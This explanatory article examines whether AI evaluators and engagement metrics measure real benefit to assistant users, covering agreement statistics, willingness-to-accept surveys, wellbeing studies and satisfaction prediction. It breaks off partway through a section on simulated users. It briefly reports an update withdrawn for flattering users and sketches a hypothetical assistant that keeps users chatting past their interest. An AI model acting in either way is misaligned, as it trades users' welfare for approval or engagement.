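# Can AI evaluators measure whether an assistant benefits its users?

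## What counts as value to a user, and how an AI evaluator works

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and can often carry out tasks with other software. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model trained on enormous amounts of text. By July 2025, some 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). That is too much for people to read, and most users would not want company staff reading their conversations. Companies therefore use language models to read them. An *AI evaluator* is a language model instructed to score or label another model's answers or conversations. Much of the research literature calls it an LLM judge.

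Some of the labels only describe use, such as whether a message concerns paid work, while others are claims about value. For its January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude set questions about anonymised conversations and used the answers to estimate, among other things, how often Claude succeeds at what people ask of it. A success rate like this may not track how much better off people are. How closely it does depends on what evidence the evaluator receives and what anyone has checked its scores against.

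### Benefit as a difference between two situations

*User benefit* is how much better the user fares with the assistant than the same user would have fared without it:

B = Y(with assistant) − Y(without assistant)

Y stands for whatever result matters, signed so that higher is better. Suppose a woman writes a grant application in three hours with an assistant's help. If she would have needed five hours without it, the benefit is two hours. If she would have needed two and a half, the assistant slowed her down by thirty minutes, even though the conversation and the finished application might look the same. "Without" usually means using a search engine, a colleague or a textbook instead, or giving up on the task.

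Only one of the two situations ever happens, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. She wrote the application once. A second application without the assistant would be a different piece of work, and by then she would have had practice. Researchers can get around this by comparing group averages instead of measuring the benefit to one person. If they assign people at random to work with or without the assistant, the group without it shows roughly how the other group would have done without it, and the difference between the group averages estimates the average B.

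Comparing people who chose to use the assistant with people who did not is much weaker, because the observed gap has two parts:

users' average Y − non-users' average Y = average B among users + the gap that would have existed anyway

If quick programmers take up assistants earlier than slow ones, the gap includes their head start.

Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs*, a guide from the early days of ChatGPT, calls the with-and-without comparison a "0-1 experiment". One group gets a product with the language-model feature, and the control group gets the product without it. Once a feature has launched, companies mostly compare the current version with a new one instead. That test can show that the new version is better, but not that either version leaves people better off than having no assistant.

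Four outcomes matter here: whether the user's problem got solved, how much time it took, what skill the user gained, and whether the user's life went better, including their mood, health and relationships. A gain in one can come with a loss in another. A student who hands in a good essay an hour early may have learned less than one who struggled through it, so a claim that an assistant "helps" is incomplete until someone says which outcome they mean and when they measured it.

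All four are hard to record, so companies use *proxies*, easily recorded quantities that stand in for the ones that matter. *Engagement* is how much and how often people use the product. *Satisfaction* is a favourable rating of a conversation, from the user or someone standing in for the user. *Judged quality* is a score for the answer itself, and AI evaluators are used mostly to give these scores. Microsoft lists many engagement and satisfaction measures, from days of active use to thumbs-up ratings, but warns that not all engagement provides value. It also treats repeated rewording of a request as a sign that the first answer failed. Rewording makes a conversation longer, so the same failure can raise an engagement count.

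### From transcript to score

An AI evaluator starts with the *transcript*, the stored record of a conversation between a user and an assistant, including any tool use. Turning transcripts into a published number takes several steps, each of which discards some information.

The first step is to choose the conversations. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and took one message from each. They excluded users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, users who gave their age as under 18, and deleted conversations. A separate tool then removed personal details. The evaluator received the chosen message and up to ten earlier ones, each cut off at 5,000 characters.

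Some pipelines write a summary before labelling or scoring a conversation. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a model first condensed everything a user had asked into a short description of that user, and a second step labelled each conversation using that description as context. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) tests evaluators that summarise a conversation, or answer fixed questions about it, before scoring it. A summary can supply context that one conversation lacks. It can also omit the one line where the user said the advice had not worked, and a scorer that sees only the summary cannot recover that line.

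The evaluator also receives instructions and a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The rubric in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) is fairly typical. Its criteria are whether the response addresses the user's request, provides actionable and sufficient information, and is easy to understand. These are all properties of the response, and none concerns what the user would have done without the assistant, so a rubric like this covers at most part of Y(with assistant).

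The evaluator then returns a label, a number (from 0 to 10, for example), or a choice between two conversations. Choosing between two conversations is often easier than scoring one, but it only shows which is better, not whether either is useful.

Finally, analysts average the scores or count the labels over many conversations. Random errors mostly cancel out in a large sample, but consistent bias remains. If an evaluator calls 5% too many conversations successful, increasing the sample from a thousand to a million will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure.

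### What a transcript leaves out

The record of a conversation covers only the conversation itself. It seldom shows how skilled the user already was, and it does not show whether she checked the answer against another source, used it, rewrote it or threw it away. If she asked for help with a repair, the record does not show whether the repair had held a month later or whether she could do the next one unaided.

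Two people can have word-for-word the same exchange about a tax form and benefit by very different amounts. One might be an accountant who would have found the rule in a minute, and the other someone who would have missed the deadline and paid a fine. An evaluator that works from the text has no basis for scoring them differently. Even a more capable model could at most give the average benefit among people who produce similar transcripts, and learning that average would require results from outside the transcripts.

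Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June report that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions, and described a user survey it had launched in April. A survey usefully adds what people believe about their own situation, but they can still only guess how they would have managed without Claude.

A test of phone agents, assistants that operate a phone on someone's behalf, shows how much the missing facts can matter. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 130 requests with details left out, such as a request to book the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agents could work out some of the details from the user's past activity and had to ask for the others. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the required actions, but it got everything right for the user on only 47.7% of tasks. Agents often guessed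 a missing detail or accepted the app's default, so they could book a table for a time the user didn't want. The evaluator could detect such errors because the researchers gave it the user's profile, the hidden facts of the task and a rubric specific to that task, none of which comes with an ordinary transcript.

### How researchers measure agreement

To check an evaluator, researchers usually ask people to label the same items and then compare the labels. The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which the two labels match. It makes an evaluator look better than it is whenever one label is much more common than the other. That is normal for assistants. For example, thumbs-up made up 86% of the explicit feedback that Chatterji and colleagues examined.

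*Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, give the standard formula:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For example, suppose a person and an evaluator each call 90 of 100 conversations helpful. They agree on "helpful" 82 times and on "unhelpful" twice, so P_o = 0.84. Two raters who each said "helpful" 90% of the time at random would agree almost as often, with P_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. An evaluator that called every conversation helpful would match the person 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

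By a common but arbitrary convention, kappa values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. For ordered scores, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two scores are close but not identical.

*Spearman correlation* converts two sets of scores to ranks and measures how closely the ranks match, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). It ignores the level of the scores, so it stays the same if an evaluator adds two points to every score. This makes it useful for finding out which of several assistants is better, but misleading as a measure of how good any of them is. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation is also unaffected by a constant shift. Han and colleagues give the example of an evaluator that always scores 0.3 points too low, whose correlation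 with people's scores might be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45.

Unlike the other measures here, *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires knowing whether each case was a success or a failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. If two successes score 8 and 6 and two failures score 7 and 3, the success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

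### Agreement depends on what the evaluator is judging

Ning and colleagues had people check 100 of their phone-agent runs. The evaluator agreed with them on 95.7% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.89, and on 97.0% of verdicts about whether the whole task succeeded, with a kappa of 0.94. Those figures can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of judgement. Chatterji and colleagues ran several classifiers over the same public set of chatbot messages. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, tested an evaluator on a chatbot that explains a university's rules for postponing exams.

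| What people and the evaluator labelled | Study | κ between people | κ between evaluator and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is work-related | Chatterji and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | Chatterji and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic of the conversation | Chatterji and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Quality of the interaction | Chatterji and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.14 |
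| Whether the policy documents support the answer (groundedness) | Farinas and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Whether the answer is correct | Farinas and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.14 |

(The evaluator can beat the human figure because the comparison is with the pooled view of several people, which is steadier than any one of them. Farinas and colleagues use a weighted kappa, so the two studies are only roughly comparable.)

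AI and human labels agree well on what a message is about but poorly on whether the exchange went well. The human annotators did not agree with each other on interaction quality, so there was hardly a human verdict for the evaluator to match. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the difficulty of inferring satisfaction from text alone. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small sample of practice interviews for medical students. Human raters barely agreed on how natural or fluent a dialogue was, and the evaluator did much better on checklist scoring than on style.

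Disagreement among people does not explain the evaluator's result on the university chatbot, though. The three raters were nearly unanimous on groundedness, but the evaluator, GPT-5.4, still reached only 0.40, giving the same mark as the human consensus on 28 of 39 answers. On correctness, it matched the consensus on 18 of 43 answers and was more generous than the raters.

Farinas and colleagues then had their raters score answers from a full-precision version of the chatbot's model instead of the compressed one in the app. Kappa for correctness rose from 0.14 to 0.46, with the same questions, rubric and evaluator. So kappa depends on the answers being scored as well as on the evaluator, and a figure from good answers may not hold for bad ones. The human raters also recorded a clear gain in correctness between the two versions, from 1.24 to 1.43 on a scale of 0 to 2, while the evaluator recorded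 a much smaller one. With 43 questions, this is suggestive at best, but it is a concern for measuring benefit, because benefit is a difference and the evaluator understated one here.

Results also depend on who supplies the reference labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies with raw agreement between 0.66 and 0.96, and notes that one evaluator's agreement fell from 0.83 to 0.51 when it had to match the majority of experts rather than at least one. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares worked examples and finds that evaluators and people tend to agree on questions that a fact can settle but diverge on advice whose value depends on someone's circumstances. On health questions, even when the medical content was accurate, the evaluators tended to overlook cost, access to care and the need for reassurance, which determine whether a patient can act on the advice.

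### Reliability, agreement and construct validity

An evaluator is *reliable* in the narrow sense if it gives the same answer twice. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. The models gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters. Those raters correlated 0.967 with one another. Both models are old and weak by current standards, so we can infer little from these results about the evaluators that companies use now, but for any evaluator, repeating a score doesn't show that the score is right.

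Agreement with raters is a stronger test, but the raters may be responding to something other than the quality of interest. *Construct validity* is whether a score measures what people say it measures. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test this with two experiments in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. In the first, they make an edit that should not affect the verdict, such as a change of format, and count how often the verdict stays the same. In the second, they make a small edit that should affect the verdict and count how often it changes. Neither rate limits the other, because an evaluator that always returns the same verdict scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

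Chen and colleagues tested whether evaluators could judge if a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A relevant edit, meaning one that human annotators decided changed the correct verdict, might turn a method that "may improve performance in this basin" into one that improves performance in all basins. Across seven evaluators, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the irrelevant edits and changed under only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Judging whether a scientific claim is overstated differs from judging whether a response helps a user, so the rates for helpfulness could be better or worse. Chen and colleagues also found that simple predictors using only surface features, such as length, could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets, where guessing between two options would get about half. Some of an evaluator's agreement with people can therefore come from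 surface features rather than from judging quality.

A better model will not necessarily fix an invalid measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a study that was meant to count the false statements language models asserted while working as a team. The study's evaluator counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including a model's reports of its teammates' mistakes. Three capable evaluators reproduced the error when the researchers scored them the same way. The miscounting was also correlated with the treatment under test, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise. A company could make the same kind of mistake with a helpfulness rubric if its evaluator accurately judged whether answers were relevant and clear, but the company reported the result as benefit to users.

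## Whether heavy use shows benefit

A company can measure engagement without an AI evaluator because its servers already count messages, minutes and return visits. These counts record what people did, regardless of what they or a model thought of it. One can reasonably argue that heavy use is evidence of benefit. Someone who has used an assistant every working day for a year has had hundreds of chances to notice if it wastes her time, and she could easily have used a search engine instead. She might try it once out of curiosity, but the simplest explanation for a year of use is that she expects to do better with the assistant than without it.

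Economists have tried to put a price on that expectation by asking people how much money they would need to go without.

### What people would accept to give AI up

A free chatbot adds almost nothing to gross domestic product, however useful people find it. That usefulness counts toward *consumer surplus*, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated this surplus by surveying 1,491 American users of AI in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. The survey asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The answer puts a bound on the person's *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment they would take to give up something they already have. If someone says yes to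 $50, a month of AI is worth at most $50 to them, and if they say no, it is worth more.

Because the offers were random, the researchers could draw a demand curve from these yes-or-no answers. They fitted the equation

Pr(accept an offer of p dollars) = Λ(α + β ln p)

where Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α and β come from the data. The median willingness to accept is the offer that half of users would take, exp(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve showing what share of users would keep AI at each price, from $0 to $500.

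For March 2026, the mean value per user was $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million American users and twelve months gives a surplus of about $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, compared with roughly $7 billion in American revenue for the main providers. By July 2026, the estimate had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March and the growth came from new users.

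In March 2026, the median user would have gone a month without any AI for about $11, while 12% of users turned down $500. Even if we count each of that 12% at exactly $500, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean, so about an eighth of users account for nearly half of the estimated surplus. In earlier figures that Collis presented, 44% of users would have given up the tools for $1.

The experiment supports engagement as a proxy for benefit in one respect. How often people used AI predicted how much they valued it better than anything else in the survey, and the median valuation was about $37 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent ones.

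Willingness to accept has an advantage over a usage log because users must compare a month with AI to a month without it, which is the comparison that defines user benefit. It also covers everything the user cares about, including things that would never appear in a transcript. But users have to predict what the month without AI would be like, and nobody in these surveys actually had to go without it. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, the original test of the method, compared hypothetical offers with experiments that gave participants a reason to answer truthfully. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still list hypothetical answers as a limitation of the AI estimates, and think the change in the estimates between surveys is more informative than their level.

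A high price can also reflect something other than benefit. A smoker might refuse $500 to stop for a month because stopping is unpleasant. A junior analyst might refuse the same offer to stop using AI because all her colleagues use it and she would fall behind, even if the office would be no worse off had none of them started. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out "digital addiction" and any loss or gain of expertise.

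A company also cannot claim the surplus for its own product. The question was about giving up every AI tool at once, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in their valuations. Someone who would want $200 to give up all AI tools might switch from one to another without being paid.

### Two selves and one record of choices

A deeper problem with inferring benefit from use is that behaviour does not always reveal preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host concludes that he wants more and refills it, and the guest finishes that one too. But he wanted the chips only while they were in front of him, and he goes home feeling that he ate too much.

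Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having two selves, an impulsive one that goes for whatever appeals right now and a reflective one that cares about how things turn out. Both act through the same clicks, so a company can't tell which self made a choice. The researchers argue that this problem is more fundamental than bad incentives, because even a company that sincerely wanted to make its users happy would go wrong if it learned what they want from what they do.

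A simplified case shows how use can rise while welfare falls. Suppose a man asks an assistant to plan a weekend trip. Let v be the value his reflective self places on each ten minutes of the conversation, and let c be the value of what he would otherwise do with that time. His welfare from the session is

W = Σ (v − c)

Suppose a user is planning a trip with an assistant. The first ten minutes are worth 8 to him because they produce a plan, the next ten are worth 4 because they improve it, and anything after that is worth nothing. His time is worth 2 per ten minutes. Version A of the assistant gives him the plan and stops. Version B ends every reply with something tempting, such as a quiz about what kind of traveller he is, and his impulsive self keeps him there for another half hour.

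| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use | 20 | 50 |
| Value of the conversation | 12 | 12 |
| Cost of his time | 4 | 10 |
| Welfare | 8 | 2 |

Use has gone up by 150% and welfare has gone down by three quarters. If the company compares the two versions by minutes of use, it will choose B.

Return visits would not reveal the mistake. He is still better off with version B than with no assistant, so his reflective self is right to open it again the next weekend. He would do better to stay away only if the session ran past an hour. He might then stop using the app if his reflective self decides whether to open it, but if his impulsive self decides that too, he will keep coming back to something that leaves him worse off.

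Willingness to accept works a little better here, because a survey question about next month lets the user answer on reflection. He would ask for some payment to give up version B. But the company would learn only that B is worth something to him, not that A was worth four times as much.

How often real assistants resemble version B is an empirical question. People mostly use assistants to get something done, so impulse drives that use less than it drives eating chips or scrolling an endless feed. The worry is greater for conversation that is pleasant in itself. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that the comfort of talking to an AI companion shows up immediately in engagement and satisfaction data, while any effect on the person's other relationships is much harder to see.

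### When a better assistant gets less use

Use can also fall as benefit rises, even when users have perfect self-control. If an assistant fixes a user's broken spreadsheet in two messages instead of nine, she is better off and the message count drops. If it also explains the fix well enough that she can do the next one herself, she doesn't need to return for help the following week.

An improvement to an assistant can reduce the number of messages each task takes, but people also bring more work to a tool that handles it quickly. Total messages can therefore fall or rise. Suppose a user goes from 10 tasks a month at nine messages each to 20 tasks at three messages each. She gets twice as much done, while her messages fall from 90 to 60. If she brought 40 tasks instead of 20, her messages would rise to 120. So we can't infer much from a rise or fall in use until we know what happened to the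 tasks.

Even after reading the conversations, an AI evaluator would find it hard to separate messages that made progress from messages that repaired a failure. Microsoft's guide treats repeated rewording as a sign of failure, but it isn't always one. In early results from outside researchers that Anthropic has published, friction was common and often productive. Users who worked out where a request was unclear and tried again tended to get better results. Rewording a request three times could waste a user's time or help her figure out what she wanted.

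Language models may also misjudge what people find engaging. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They then asked models to write answers aimed at different levels of engagement. When aiming higher, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real votes correlated more with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing, and slightly negatively with explicit reasoning. When the researchers used the pattern in the models' answers to predict votes on the real ones, the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.04 for the four model families, no better than guessing. Votes on a public answer differ from use of an assistant, so this evidence is indirect. Still, a company has little reason to ask a model to estimate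 engagement when it can measure engagement directly.

### How much people use Claude and how they say their lives are going

If heavy use made people better or worse off overall, we might expect heavy and light users to report different levels of wellbeing. In a study of this published in December 2026, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, asking about their life satisfaction, confidence in their capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships. About 70% of the March respondents said that their lives were going well or very well, according to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026).

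Active minutes, days of use and number of conversations on Claude's website had no association with any of the four measures, and even the heaviest 1% of users showed no sign of lower wellbeing, according to HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες*. However, people who spent more time with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported somewhat higher satisfaction and confidence, though this group was small.

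People who used AI more intentionally scored higher on all four wellbeing measures, most clearly on self-knowledge. El Comercio's *El impacto de la IA en nuestro bienestar no depende del tiempo* reports that 86% of participants called their use a deliberate decision and 76% felt in control of how much they used it, while 38% admitted to sometimes turning to AI out of habit. The link between intention and wellbeing fits the two-selves model, in which the same number of minutes can come from either self.

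This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because participants reported both their own intentionality and their own wellbeing, while usage data came from their accounts. People who view their lives positively may rate both highly, which would create a link between the two but not with minutes of use. Age could also explain part of the link. Average intentionality rose from 3.54 among 18-to-24-year-olds to 4.50 among people aged 65 or over (Infobae, *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor*, 2026), and younger participants also reported lower wellbeing.

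The study's other limits bear more directly on heavy use. Diario TI's *Anthropic: cómo se usa la IA importa más que cuánto* lists most of them. The participants were paid volunteers, and heavy users and paying subscribers were over-represented. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, and no outside body reviewed the study. Only 28% of participants completed the second survey, and those who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. The September results may therefore leave out the people who had decided that Claude wasn't doing them any good.

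Most importantly, the study had no group of non-users. It compares people who use Claude a lot with people who use it less, and Claude could have helped or harmed all of them by a similar amount. The flat result could also come from effects that cancel out. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and no change for the rest. The average across such a group would be close to zero even if many members were affected.

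Over the six months, participants' average confidence in their capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among those aged 18 to 24. Changes in how much they used Claude did not explain the drop. A News reports that people who increased their use felt slightly more capable, though that association was no longer statistically significant after the study's broadest correction. A company that tracked only usage would have missed the decline, whatever caused it.

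### Taking AI away for two weeks

An experiment can supply the comparison that Anthropic's study lacks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The one-day group was the control. Because its members also had to give up AI assistants, they were less likely to guess what the researchers hoped to find or to quit in disappointment.

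Average loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations of loneliness at the start (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). That difference would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also reported more social support and saw more people in person. Some participants described asking a relative or colleague for something they would normally have asked ChatGPT for. Mood, broader psychological wellbeing and hours worked did not change significantly.

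The evidence for the loneliness effect is suggestive but not strong. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be twice as large as the estimate or close to zero. The researchers preregistered separate predictions about loneliness and emotional state but did not adjust for testing both. A simple correction for two tests would double the p-value to about 0.06, just over the usual threshold. They had also planned a simpler analysis, comparing only the start and end of the trial, but switched to one that used every survey wave. They report that the planned type of analysis gave estimates of similar size and direction.

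Dropout is a bigger worry, because about 26% of the control group failed to complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the control participants who left were less lonely than those who stayed, their departure would make abstaining look better than it was. The researchers' statistical method handles missing answers well only if the information they collected accounts for who dropped out. Participants who complied for two weeks also received a bonus of $80, while those in the control group received $5.71, and the extra money might itself have led people to go out more. Everyone knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness.

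Some results suggest a real effect. The gap between the groups in daily social contact widened over the two weeks, as we'd expect if people were gradually changing their habits. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness had grown somewhat, to −0.16, though only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey. We should probably treat the finding as a plausible hypothesis supported by one decent experiment.

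Daily time spent on AI is the number most readily available to a company, but it did not predict who would be less lonely after giving AI up (β = 0.002, p = 0.97). People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more from giving it up.

Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would accept $40 a week, or a little over $170 a month, to abstain from AI. This excluded the minority who account for much of the consumer surplus estimated in the price surveys, so we don't know how two weeks without AI would have affected them. Participants were slightly lonelier with AI but could still have been better off overall, because an assistant could easily help with work while displacing some company. Zhao and colleagues recorded how many hours people worked but not how much they got done.

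A longer experiment varied how people used a chatbot instead of whether they had one. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. In the updated version of the paper, none of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in.

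The trial randomly assigned the voice and the type of conversation, but each person decided how long to spend beyond the required minimum. It therefore doesn't show that heavy use does harm, since loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more. The association with heavy use is observational, as is the absence of one in Anthropic's study, and the two results could differ just because different sorts of people became heavy users. Measuring the effect of heavy use would require randomly assigning the amount of use.

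### What companies say they aim for

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) a few months after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter people. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also said it watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Whether people did what they came to do is close to user benefit. Return visits are a weaker sign, as the trip-planning example shows, because people will keep returning to a product that has become much worse for them as long as it is still better than nothing.

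Anthropic describes its aim in terms of wellbeing. It examined how often Claude was *sycophantic* (too flattering or agreeable) when people asked for personal guidance. Anthropic says the results shaped the training of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It has also offered $5 million in grants for independent tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. Anthropic conceded when it announced the grants that the industry was still working out clear standards for how models should behave when people turn to them for emotional support.

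Outsiders can't check statements like these without seeing which measures the company uses to decide whether to launch a new version and what it rewards during training. Anthropic has partly opened its usage data in a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Each group designed its own analysis of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and tested it on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final versions, and the company ran them on its own data. The researchers did not receive the transcripts, according to *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, an account of the pilot by the compliance firm Captain Compliance.

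That arrangement protects users' privacy and lets outside researchers ask questions that the company might not have thought of or wanted to ask. The researchers still rely on Anthropic to draw the sample and run the analysis correctly. Because the data consist of conversations, they could study how often people seem frustrated with Claude, but not whether Anthropic had ever rejected a change for leaving users worse off even though it increased use.

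## Whether a satisfied user was helped

Instead of counting visits, a company can ask people to rate its answers, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but most people ignore them. Zhao, Patterson and colleagues report in *From Metrics to Meaning* that fewer than 5% of answers from one chatbot at Amazon receive a rating. Companies have therefore begun to use AI evaluators to estimate how satisfied everyone else was. Even an accurate estimate can mislead them, because people can leave a conversation satisfied without having got what they needed.

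### Predicting satisfaction from a transcript

Trendyol, Türkiye's largest e-commerce platform, runs an assistant that answers shoppers' questions about products. It finds similar past questions and bases its reply on their answers. *Whom to Trust?* (Türkmen and Keleş, 2026) draws on about 150,000 of these exchanges to compare four AI evaluators with the shoppers' own ratings. Each evaluator received the question, the earlier answers the assistant had found, its reply, its instructions and ten worked examples. The evaluator then judged whether the shopper was satisfied and, if not, picked one of the four reasons the app offers unhappy shoppers.

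| Evaluator | Share it called satisfied | Share matching the shopper's rating | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.5% | 0.15 |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 72.5% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 73.5% | 0.20 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78.7% | 75.0% | 0.27 |
| Answering "satisfied" every time | 100% | 77.2% | 0 |

The last row shows a rule that calls every shopper satisfied, which is right 77.2% of the time because 77.2% of shoppers were satisfied. All four models agreed with the shoppers less often than this rule did, although the rule can never find a dissatisfied shopper. Claude 4 Sonnet's figures imply that it caught about 42% of the dissatisfied shoppers, and that more than half of those it called dissatisfied were satisfied. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

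o4-mini's estimate of overall satisfaction was within a percentage point of the true figure, which might seem good enough for a company that only wants the average. But it got there because its errors in each direction cancelled out, and they didn't cancel for every kind of question. When the assistant had found little relevant material, 61.1% of shoppers were still satisfied, while the evaluators' estimates ran from 35.4% to 53.4%. When shoppers gave an order instead of asking a question, 73.7% were satisfied, but Gemini and Claude put the figure at about 88%. The evaluators' instructions may explain part of that gap. They told the evaluator to reward the assistant for answering a request such as "send red color" with "I am sorry, I don't know", which a shopper who wanted the red one might not appreciate.

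Shoppers and evaluators also gave different reasons for dissatisfaction. Among unhappy shoppers, 62.3% complained that the answer was incomplete and only 14.2% that it was misleading or incorrect. The evaluators called the answer misleading or incorrect in 39% to 62% of the cases they marked as dissatisfied. They could compare the reply with the material behind it, whereas shoppers saw only the reply. A shopper can tell immediately that an answer has skipped half her question, but she may not learn that a drill bit doesn't fit until it arrives. In some of these disagreements, the evaluator may have correctly found an error in the answer but wrongly concluded that the shopper was dissatisfied. The data don't include how the purchases turned out, so we can't say how often this happened.

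At Amazon, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues tried to estimate how an update to the chatbot changed average satisfaction, without predicting each user's reaction. A language model gives every answer six scores between 0 and 1, for qualities such as how closely it sticks to its sources and how much of the question it covers. Using the few answers that have ratings, the researchers fit a function f that predicts the rating from the six scores. They then apply f to answers from before and after the update:

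estimated effect = average f(scores) after − average f(scores) before

Economists call this a *surrogate index* because the scores stand in for an outcome that is mostly missing. For one topic, users' ratings fell by 0.362 after an update, while the index fell by only 0.029. Over all questions, ratings rose by 0.164 while the index fell by 0.059.

The researchers trusted the index more than the ratings, because people with strong feelings are more likely to click a button. Ratings do have this problem. About 85% of the chatbot's ratings in March were thumbs-down, whereas most of the ChatGPT feedback that Chatterji and colleagues examined was thumbs-up. But the index has the same problem, because f comes from those self-selected ratings. Applying it to everyone assumes that people who never click respond to quality in the same way as people who do. An index made from scores that barely predict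 ratings would also produce small effects, so the small estimate for the one topic isn't evidence that the method has removed a bias. The test also wasn't randomised. The number of questions rose from 1,413 in February to 6,616 in March, and the mix of users may have changed too.

The method also requires that an update affect ratings only through the six scores. None of these scores measures tone, so if an update made the chatbot more flattering and users liked that, the index would not capture the effect.

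### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Even a perfect prediction of satisfaction wouldn't show whether the user's problem was solved. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), by another Amazon team, compares satisfaction with a record of what happened. It studies a common way of choosing between versions of a customer-service agent. *Simulated users*, which are language models playing customers, talk to each version. An AI evaluator scores the transcripts, and the company releases the version with the higher score.

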